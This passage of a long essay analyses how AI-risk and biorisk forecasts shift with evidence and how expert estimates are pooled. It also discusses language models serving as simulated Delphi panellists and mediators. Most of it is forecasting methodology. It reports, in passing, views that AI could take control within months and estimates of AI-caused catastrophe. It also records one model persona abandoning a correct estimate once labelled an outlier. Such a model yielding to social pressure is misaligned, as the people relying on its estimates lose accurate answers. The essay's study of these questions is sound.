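The forecasters had also said how they would estimate outbreak risk if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. Their median estimate would be 0.3% if only 5% of participants succeeded with or without models, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

The actual result was close to the 5% case, and the forecasters ended at 0.2%, slightly below what they had said. A failure by 2026 models ought to be more reassuring than a failure by 2025 models, so they moved a little further than their answers implied. Because the medians are rounded, this is a reasonable match. It is much better than one might have feared, given how much the 2023 participants' answers about the same hypothetical disasters differed after ten minutes and after an hour.

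The forecasters' initial estimate of the risk is harder to explain. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of beginners with models to succeed, which is close to the success rate they linked to a risk of 0.7%. Yet the median estimate of the risk was 0.3%. Because the medians were calculated separately, they cannot prove that any one person was inconsistent, and forecasters may have thought about the link differently by the second survey. But many of them seem not to have accounted for their expectations about beginners when they first estimated the risk, just as participants in the 2022 tournament apparently failed to connect their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster. Forecasters who left those expectations out would have little reason to lower their estimate after learning that beginners were less capable than they had thought.

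The result also changed forecasts more on questions closely related to the trial. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of beginners' ability to carry out the full procedure for making a virus fell much further than forecasts of an outbreak. An outbreak depends on many other things that a laboratory trial cannot measure, such as whether anyone wants to cause one. The people who predicted the trial best had started with only slightly lower estimates of the risk than everyone else.

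One trial also doesn't settle what people can learn from models. Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift* describes an experiment conducted entirely on screens, in which non-experts with language models beat those with only the internet on nearly all tasks, and sometimes beat experts. Someone worried about biological weapons can cite that result, and a sceptic can reply with the laboratory result. To avoid this, an organiser must get both sides to agree beforehand on which kind of experiment counts.

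### A condition that came true early

An organiser can also collect conditional forecasts without running an experiment, then wait to see which conditions come true. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

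The researchers then tested the models and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team in April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably met another of the thirteen conditions.

According to their own conditional forecasts, the experts should now put the risk at about 1.5%. Nobody has published a second round with the same people, but Parry and colleagues started their survey of the laboratory trial after August 2025, when o3's score was already public, and their forecasters' median was still 0.3%. Theirs was a different panel with a larger share of superforecasters. Their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, which should have raised the figure. If the conditional forecasts accurately predicted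 what informed people would think once the condition came true, one would expect a median well above 0.3%.

People may have changed their minds about what the test means. An expert who imagines a machine that equals the best virologists may picture one that could guide a beginner through the whole procedure. Once an ordinary chatbot gets that score, the expert may see the test as easier or less relevant. Hong and colleagues' result gives some support to this reassessment, because their participants could use o3, among other models, and still failed nearly every time. But a sceptic could use the same reasoning to dismiss every warning sign as soon as it appeared. Requiring forecasters to write down in advance what they thought a machine with that score could do, and why, would help to distinguish a justified reassessment from such a dismissal.

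If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert would put the risk at 1.25%. With stronger safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, that estimate would fall back to 0.4%.

### Nine months of events

Researchers can't run an experiment on AI catastrophe, but AI changes quickly enough for ordinary news to take the place of one. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month in a longitudinal panel, which *Introducing LEAP* presented as a three-year project. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer for the first time.

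The question used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists estimated how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

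That is a fall of about half, without any organised debate between the groups. It happened because both groups moved in the same direction and the superforecasters moved further, as one would expect if both had seen the same evidence and the superforecasters had started out more doubtful. Among individuals, about 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Some of these changes were probably noise, since it is hard to think of news in those months that would make AI look much less important.

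Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive has also shrunk. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected it 14 years later than the experts did. The 2026 panel used a different definition, and its median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence in 2047, compared with 2050 for the median expert. But whether AI kills people is a separate question from when it arrives or how important it becomes, since electricity reached level 8 without threatening human survival.

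### The timeline revisions of November 2026

The sharpest recent change in forecasts came from people who were already worried. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their forecasts then moved closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value above all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little.

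Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4%. They now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%.

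This is close to the design of the laboratory trial, because the group had published a numerical forecast that the new evidence could contradict. The evidence also moved the group much further than two months of debate moved either side in 2023. But it was an expert judgement about one company, and the group relied on METR to have judged well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of such revisions but objected that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. On that view, people changed their forecasts when a source they trusted confirmed the news. Mowshowitz also put the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under one half, so not everyone who shares most of the group's worries adopted its date.

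A sceptic who distrusts METR might not have changed their mind at all. Before using a report like this one to settle a dispute, an organiser would need to find an evaluator both camps accept, much as psychologists choose an arbiter before they collect data.

### From dates to danger

Shorter timelines could raise estimates of the risk of catastrophe because they leave less time to make AI safe. Lifland and colleagues draw this conclusion and call for a pause. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months. Lifland's group and Christiano had been warning about AI for years, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a sceptic would react to the same news.

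The longitudinal panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect might be. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
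| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If these are the only two possibilities, and the METR report raises someone's probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, their risk estimate for 2100 would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. Even this large change in their view of timelines, a tripling, would not quite double their estimate of the risk.

The same news would also leave the relative gap unchanged. Suppose a sceptic agrees that rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely, but puts the risk at 0.02% without rapid progress and 0.1% with it, while the typical expert puts it at 2% and 10%. The news would raise the sceptic's overall estimate from 0.036% to 0.068%. Both people's estimates would nearly double, but the expert's would still be 100 times as high, and the gap in percentage points would widen. In the 2022 tournament, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 also raised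 both groups' estimates without closing the gap.

The panel's figures are an imperfect guide. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that even the "slow" scenario in the panel's first survey describes something close to human-level AI by 2030. If so, the 2% is an estimate for a world with very capable AI, and someone who expects progress to stall might give a lower one. The institute describes the same scenario as AI that is only a capable assistant to human workers, so panellists may have understood it differently.

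The catastrophe survey also ended in June 2026, before the METR report, and had no earlier round for comparison. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12%, higher than even the 2026 panel's estimate for rapid progress. The difference may only reflect who took part, since many of the tournament's experts came from a community that worries about such risks. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that four years of faster progress than most people expected made experts in general more afraid.

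The panel could find out by asking the same people again now and comparing those who have changed their timelines with those who have not. Before METR's next report, the panel could ask concerned and sceptical members what they expect it to find and what they would think about catastrophe if it did. Showing the report to a random half of them a few weeks before the rest would provide the control group that the survey of the laboratory trial lacked.

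## Combining the estimates

At the end of both Delphi and IDEA, an analyst combines the panel's last estimates into one figure. This can make the panel's answer more accurate even if no member changes their mind. For example, if a jar holds 100 sweets and two people guess 80 and 120, the average of their guesses is exactly right, although both guesses are wrong.

Estimates of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so the kind of average the analyst uses can change the panel's combined estimate more than months of debate have. The choice would hardly matter if the estimates were close together.

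### Four ways to combine probabilities

Suppose n people give an event the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ. Each probability p corresponds to odds o = p/(1 − p). The analyst can calculate:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ) / n

median = the middle probability in order of size, or the point halfway between the middle two if n is even

geometric mean of odds = (o₁ × o₂ × ... × oₙ)^(1/n)

extremised odds = (geometric mean of odds)^γ, with γ greater than 1

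The analyst converts the last two results back into probabilities by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging people's log odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. Very small estimates therefore influence the geometric mean much more than the ordinary mean.

Extremising pushes the combined estimate away from 50%. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, then learn different, independent facts that each raise their estimate to 70%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 70%. But someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and get 84%, the same result as extremising with γ = 2. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that when forecasters have different information, a small amount of extremising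 is more likely to help than to harm. If both forecasters had learned the same fact, 70% would be right without extremising.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each formula gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies. Their example is a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and 80% if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Multiplying the odds would make no sense here because the two figures are not evidence about the same place.

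In the forecasting tournaments that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses, the median generally did better than the mean, probably because a few extreme answers can shift the mean a lot.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

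variance of the average's error = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Let σ be 10 percentage points. With 25 people whose errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average typically misses by 2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, it misses by 5.3 points, and increasing the panel to 100 people only reduces this to 5.1. Recruiting more people does not reduce the part of the error that everyone shares. When all the errors are identical, averaging "cancels nothing" (*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, 2026).

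Shared information can cause the same problem as shared mistakes. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who estimate the sum of several independent numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive. Each expert sees one private number and one common number that they all see. Suppose four experts have the private numbers 2, 1, 3 and −1, and the common number is −2. The true sum is 3. The experts expect the numbers they cannot see to be zero, so they estimate 0, −1, 1 and −3, and their mean is −0.75. All four estimates include the common number, which counts only once in the true sum. On a large panel of this kind, no formula that uses only the estimates does much better than guessing zero.

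The analyst can solve this problem by also asking the first expert to predict the second expert's estimate. The answer, −2, reveals the common number, so the analyst can work out all the private numbers and add everything up correctly. The 2022 tournament collected similar information when it paid participants to predict what experts and superforecasters would say. But Frongillo and colleagues' method requires experts to know how other people's information is distributed, and the tournament's most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

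### A panel of two camps

The table is based on a hypothetical panel of 11 sceptics who all put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.12% and 11 concerned people who all put it at 20%, the two groups' medians at the end of the 2023 collaboration. It shows the panel's combined estimate and how that changes when one more person joins or when one sceptic gives an extremely low estimate.

| Formula | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned | With one more sceptic | With one more concerned member | With one of the 11 sceptics at 0.0000001% |
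|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Median | 10.1% | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Extremised, γ = 1.5 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.27% | 0.09% |

The median is the worst choice for such a panel. When the camps are equal in size, it falls halfway between them, but adding one member moves it to one camp's estimate or the other's, and those differ by a factor of 167. The mean barely changes when one person joins, but it depends almost entirely on the share of members who are concerned. It is roughly 20% multiplied by that share, so a panel with two concerned members out of ten would have a mean of about 4%.

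The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers. If the lowest forecast rose from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%, as it did in the 2023 collaboration, that revision alone would raise this panel's geometric mean from 0.9% to 1.2%.

Extremising with γ = 2 gives the strangest result, a combined answer of 0.03%, which is a quarter of the sceptics' figure. The formula assumes everyone started at 50%, so the concerned camp's 20% counts as evidence against catastrophe. Most people in that camp would say they started much lower and the evidence raised their estimate.

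Tammet and colleagues give the correction for forecasters who have independent evidence and a common starting probability π:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

Combining a sceptic's estimate of 0.12% with a concerned person's estimate of 20% gives 0.03% if the starting point is 50%, 2.9% if it is 1%, and 23% if it is 0.1%. The last result is higher than either person's estimate because, relative to a 0.1% starting point, the sceptic has found slight evidence of danger and the concerned person has found strong evidence of it. The two camps probably disagree about the starting point too, so an analyst who picks one for them favours one side.

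That leaves the mean and the geometric mean of odds, and the mean is easier to defend when a decision depends on the answer. A minister who thinks one camp is right, but doesn't know which, should act on a risk of about 10%. The geometric mean would be more suitable if everyone had read the same evidence and their log odds differed only through random error, but the members of each camp all lean the same way. A government that spent in proportion to the risk would spend six times as much using the mean (10%) as using the geometric mean (1.7%).

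Both camps would reject the 10% average, so it is not a consensus, and no evidence favours a middling risk over a high or a low one. The average weights the camps equally because the organisers recruited 11 people from each. Anyone who publishes such an average should print the two camps' figures beside it.

### Cooke's classical model

An analyst who does not want recruitment to determine forecasters' weights needs another reason to trust some more than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed using their results on calibration questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes his method in detail.

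For each quantity, an expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst asks the calibration questions in the same format and counts how many true values fall into each interval.

The calibration score measures how well those counts fit. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that fell into the four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ the shares that should have. For N questions, the analyst calculates:

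T = 2N × (s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄))

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a narrow part of the possible range. On a scale from 0 to 100, values of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while values of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table applies this to three imaginary experts who each answered ten calibration questions.

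| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 51% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 49% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.21 | 0.2% |

Expert C is the most precise but has almost no influence, because six of the ten true values fell outside C's 90% ranges. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights. Cooke's method also gives no weight to experts below a cut-off, which the analyst chooses to maximize the combined estimate's score on the calibration questions.

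An expert with no weight can still affect the result, because every expert's answers help set the range of possible values. Hanea and Nane use a study of ice sheets to show that removing such an expert can make the combined estimate less well calibrated.

The calibration score also penalises experts who consistently guess too high or too low. In *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, Hemming gives the example of an expert whose 90% ranges contain nine of ten true values, as they should. The expert scores only 0.003 because all nine values lie in the lower half of their ranges, which means the guesses are consistently too high.

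### Whether the weights help

Most experts do badly on this test. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 had a calibration score above 0.05. If three-quarters of a typical panel are poorly calibrated, relying on the rest should help a lot.

Comparisons on the calibration questions themselves strongly favour Cooke's weights. In the 63 studies that Hanea and Nane examined, the weighted combination was clearly better calibrated than an equal-weight average in 51% and clearly worse in 8%, with little difference in the rest. In an earlier comparison, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), that comparison favoured Cooke's method because it used his own scoring formula and the questions that had determined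 the weights.

Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst calculates the weights from some calibration questions and scores the combined estimate on the others. Colson and Cooke did this for 73 studies, and the weights beat an equal-weight average in 54. Chance would rarely produce so many wins if the two methods were equally good. But the count doesn't show how large the improvements were. Also, most of the researchers who run such tests favour Cooke's method.

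Other researchers have found less benefit. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Bolger and Rowe argue that lasting differences in skill between experts are too hard to measure.

In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested the weights on yes-or-no questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a certain date. Their data came from the IARPA tournament's IDEA groups, in which 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions over four years. From the third year, the researchers put the previous year's most accurate participants into one group without telling them. This group did better than the others each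 time, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers had enough data to calculate Cooke's weights in only one year, and only for that group of strong forecasters. The weights improved the group's average slightly, but the improvement was again not statistically significant, and the researchers measured it on the same questions they had used to calculate the weights. The group was also a hard test for the weights because it had few bad forecasters to exclude. In line with this, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that the weights' advantage on panels of language models was clearest when some members were unreliable.

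Hanea and colleagues also found that participants' estimates usually improved after discussion, although the study had no control group. An organiser can combine the two methods by holding the discussion first and then weighting the second estimates. Modest evidence favours doing so, provided that the calibration questions resemble the real one.

### Carp, ice sheets and other uses

That condition is easier to meet in environmental science and biosecurity. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* lists a panel on whether Asian carp would become established in Lake Erie, with 10 experts and 15 calibration questions. The panel that Bamber and colleagues (2019) used to estimate ice-sheet loss and future sea-level rise had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. A panel on how people respond to different doses of biological weapons had 12 experts and 12 calibration questions.

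Hanea and Nane give an example of how an organiser finds suitable questions. A parasite that scientists knew only from a European oyster had reached New Zealand's native flat oyster, so there were no data on the combination. The organisers instead asked experts about the same parasite in the European oyster and a related parasite in the native one. An expert who judges both well probably understands something about how oysters and parasites interact.

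The ice-sheet panel is closer to the AI dispute in one respect, because its forecasts also extend too far ahead for anyone to score the experts on them. But scientists already measure the processes that raise sea level, and an organiser can test glaciologists on recent observations of the same ice, whereas no comparable measurements or tests exist for a catastrophe that would happen once.

The calibration questions can also be too similar. Cooke's method assumes that they are independent, but organisers often ask for the same figure in several regions or years (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). One surprise, such as a recession, then makes every answer wrong in the same direction, and a well-calibrated expert looks poorly calibrated. In simulations with dependent questions, Cooke's test failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated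 experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

### The tournament's forecasts so far

The 2022 tournament provides the best data on whether an analyst could weight AI forecasters in this way, because the same people answered short-range questions and estimated the risk of extinction. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Those 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

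Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts helped far more than choosing between the groups would have, and it did not require persuading anyone. It improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an ordinary participant and one who is more accurate than five-sixths of the others. But the median did no better than a formula that extended current trends, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change.

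The groups were equally accurate overall, but not on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
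| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Weighting participants by their results on AI alone would therefore favour the experts, but it is hard to say by how much. If the four results were independent, one could multiply the ratios between the two columns and conclude that the results were 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. However, all four depended on how fast AI improved, which is the kind of common cause Calleo warns about. If together they count as only one independent question, the ratio to use is the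 typical one for a single result, about 3.

One could use these ratios to weight the two camps, treating the concerned camp as if it had the experts' record and the sceptics as if they had the superforecasters'. A ratio of 3 would raise the panel's mean from 10% to 15%, and a ratio of 65 to almost 20%. Both calculations assume that people who foresaw higher test scores are also better judges of whether AI will kill everyone.

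The tournament results don't support that assumption. The institute found that participants' short-range accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of any long-range risk, including AI. Giving more weight to the more accurate participants would therefore produce much the same estimate of extinction risk as weighting everyone equally.

### Were the wrong questions to blame?

The 38 questions were a poor test of who understands AI risk. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, so almost any sensible forecast scored well. This is also why it was so hard to do better than by extending the trend. Only some of the questions were about AI, and a person could do well on the rest by knowing about other subjects, such as hydrogen.

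When a test separates people poorly, it can hide a real relationship. If risk estimates contain no random error, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from skill rather than luck. If it were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest that a sample of 169 people could distinguish from zero. Skill is hard to see in single forecasts. In the tournaments that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* covers, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at only about 0.13 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts in the next.

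The questions had some value, since they clearly separated participants from the public. But almost everyone in the tournament was a proven forecaster or a specialist, so differences in skill among them may have been too small to show a relationship with anything. The null result is therefore weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated, and somewhat better evidence that neither camp consists of obviously poor forecasters.

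More questions about AI would help, particularly ones on which the camps expect different answers, but they would still measure a different ability from the one that matters. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. They also advise against mixing questions about quantities with questions about whether an event will happen. Cooke's method needs many more calibration questions for events, and researchers have rarely used it for events.

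The formula also works poorly when every forecaster does badly. If one has a tiny calibration score and the rest have scores a thousand times smaller, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the first, who is still a poor judge. Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights in that case. A panel that had answered a dozen questions about AI progress in 2022 might well have been in this position, because the speed of progress surprised almost everyone.

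The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', but a "no" would be only about 1.1 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'. The superforecasters could therefore be right about this question and many like it for years without gaining much weight in the average.

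## Language models as panellists and mediators

Expert panels are slow and expensive to run. Murray and colleagues report that a two-round study like theirs on ransomware requires highly skilled experts to commit weeks or months. Researchers have therefore begun using language models for some of the work. A model can answer in place of the panellists, help opponents design a test, or break an argument into its premises so that readers can see where two people disagree.

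### Simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran the whole Delphi procedure without people. They gave one language model five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read the same briefing and gave an estimate with a written rationale. A mediator model then summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures, without attribution. The personas estimated again, and the researchers averaged the final estimates.

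Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers, because nobody can look up how much AI helps a ransomware gang. They took three published sets of hacking tests for AI agents, hid one agent's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about 5 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98.

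This is good evidence that the models can use a briefing, but weak evidence for the Delphi procedure, because the panels answered these questions only once. Some of the correlation was also easy to achieve, because on BountyBench, one of the three sets, agents are far better at repairing flaws than at finding them. A panel could come close to a high correlation just by knowing this. Within a single kind of task, the correlation averaged 0.71.

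Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. On the malware question that had split two human groups, the simulated GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 points. The human groups differed from each other by almost 17 points, so the panel was at least 11 points away from Group B, and its agreement with experts depends on which group it is compared with.

In the ransomware study, the simulated panels stayed close to the human medians on most probabilities but not on open-ended quantities. The table gives the final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest test task.

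| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the rows gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts and 158,000 for the Opus panel. The third study, on ice sheets, had a similar pattern. Under strong warming, the two models' medians for the year 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. In general, the panels diverged most on questions where the human experts were least certain, and the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is such a question.

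Murray and colleagues had already tried simulated experts in the original ransomware study, using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran only one round because a second had made little difference in early experiments. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. If the same holds for the other eight scenarios, which relied on simulated experts, their published totals are too low. Yet the Opus panel gave quantities far above the human ones for the ransomware scenario. The prompts also differed, but switching between two models from the same developer could apparently turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

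### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Five personas on one model share the same training, so their mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, and a job title in the prompt changes little. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models barely changed, at 4.4. The final answers from one model, viewed alone, would have looked nearly unanimous.

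One question in that study shows how most of such a panel can make the same mistake. The briefing listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The organisers wanted estimates of the average ransom, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and gave a first estimate of about $165,000. When the Opus mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, the only persona on its panel that had understood the question cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, saying it was an outlier. The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its answer and correctly guessed why the others were lower. The researchers could read the models' working, reword the question and run it again within minutes. Every persona's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000.

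Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Newer models may therefore give better estimates but be worse at correcting each other.

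Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine leading models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their votes held about as much information as two independent ones. The formula for correlated errors, rearranged, gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

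If the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is about 0.44, nine judges provide as much information as two independent judges, and a hundred provide as much as fewer than two and a half.

A simulated panel has a further weakness in a dispute between camps. An organiser can tell one persona to be a sceptic and another to be worried, and the model will argue both cases fluently because both are widely available online. If the two personas then converge, no actual sceptic has changed their mind. Simulated panels look more useful for rehearsal, since running one for a few dollars before the human panel meets could reveal an ambiguous question like the one about ransoms.

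### Helping opponents design a test

Psychologists have tried using a language model as an assistant in a real adversarial collaboration about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority. Rasha Kardosh, Asael Sklar and others had shown Americans sets of faces in which either a quarter were Black or a quarter were White. People overestimated the Black minority more than the White one, and the researchers concluded that knowing who is a minority in society adds to the error.

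Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, replied that dark faces simply stand out on a white background. When they repeated the experiment, the pattern depended on whether the background was white or black, and plain grey discs produced a similar pattern. Neither side gave way, and in February 2026 Kardosh and Sklar, in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, still cited the original difference as evidence for their view.

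Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought the camps together for *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published that June. Language models extracted each side's claims, arranged them to show the central disagreements, and drafted experiments that might settle them. The human collaborators refined the drafts into two experiments and preregistered them. The experiments varied which group was the minority, both in the display and where the participants lived. This separates the two explanations, because a dark face on a given background stands out equally wherever the viewer lives.

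People overestimated minorities in general, and more so when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community. This favours Kardosh's side on the main question. After both sides saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged, which is more than most earlier adversarial collaborations achieved.

How much the models contributed to this is unknown because, as Mellers and colleagues acknowledge, they did not compare the project with one that had no AI help. Most of the persuasion may have come from the new data. Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) went further by having model agents represent the competing theories, but only in a simulation with three theories of how people sort things into categories.

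The 2023 collaboration on AI risk had plenty of ideas for cruxes, and a language model could easily produce thousands more, but the collaboration lacked an experiment to run. A model might still have saved time by catching unclear wording, such as the criteria for dangerous autonomy that a reader later criticised.

### Taking arguments apart

Models can also analyse a dispute without the disputants' cooperation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme about technology and science, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third reconciled their versions. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and added premises the speaker left unstated.

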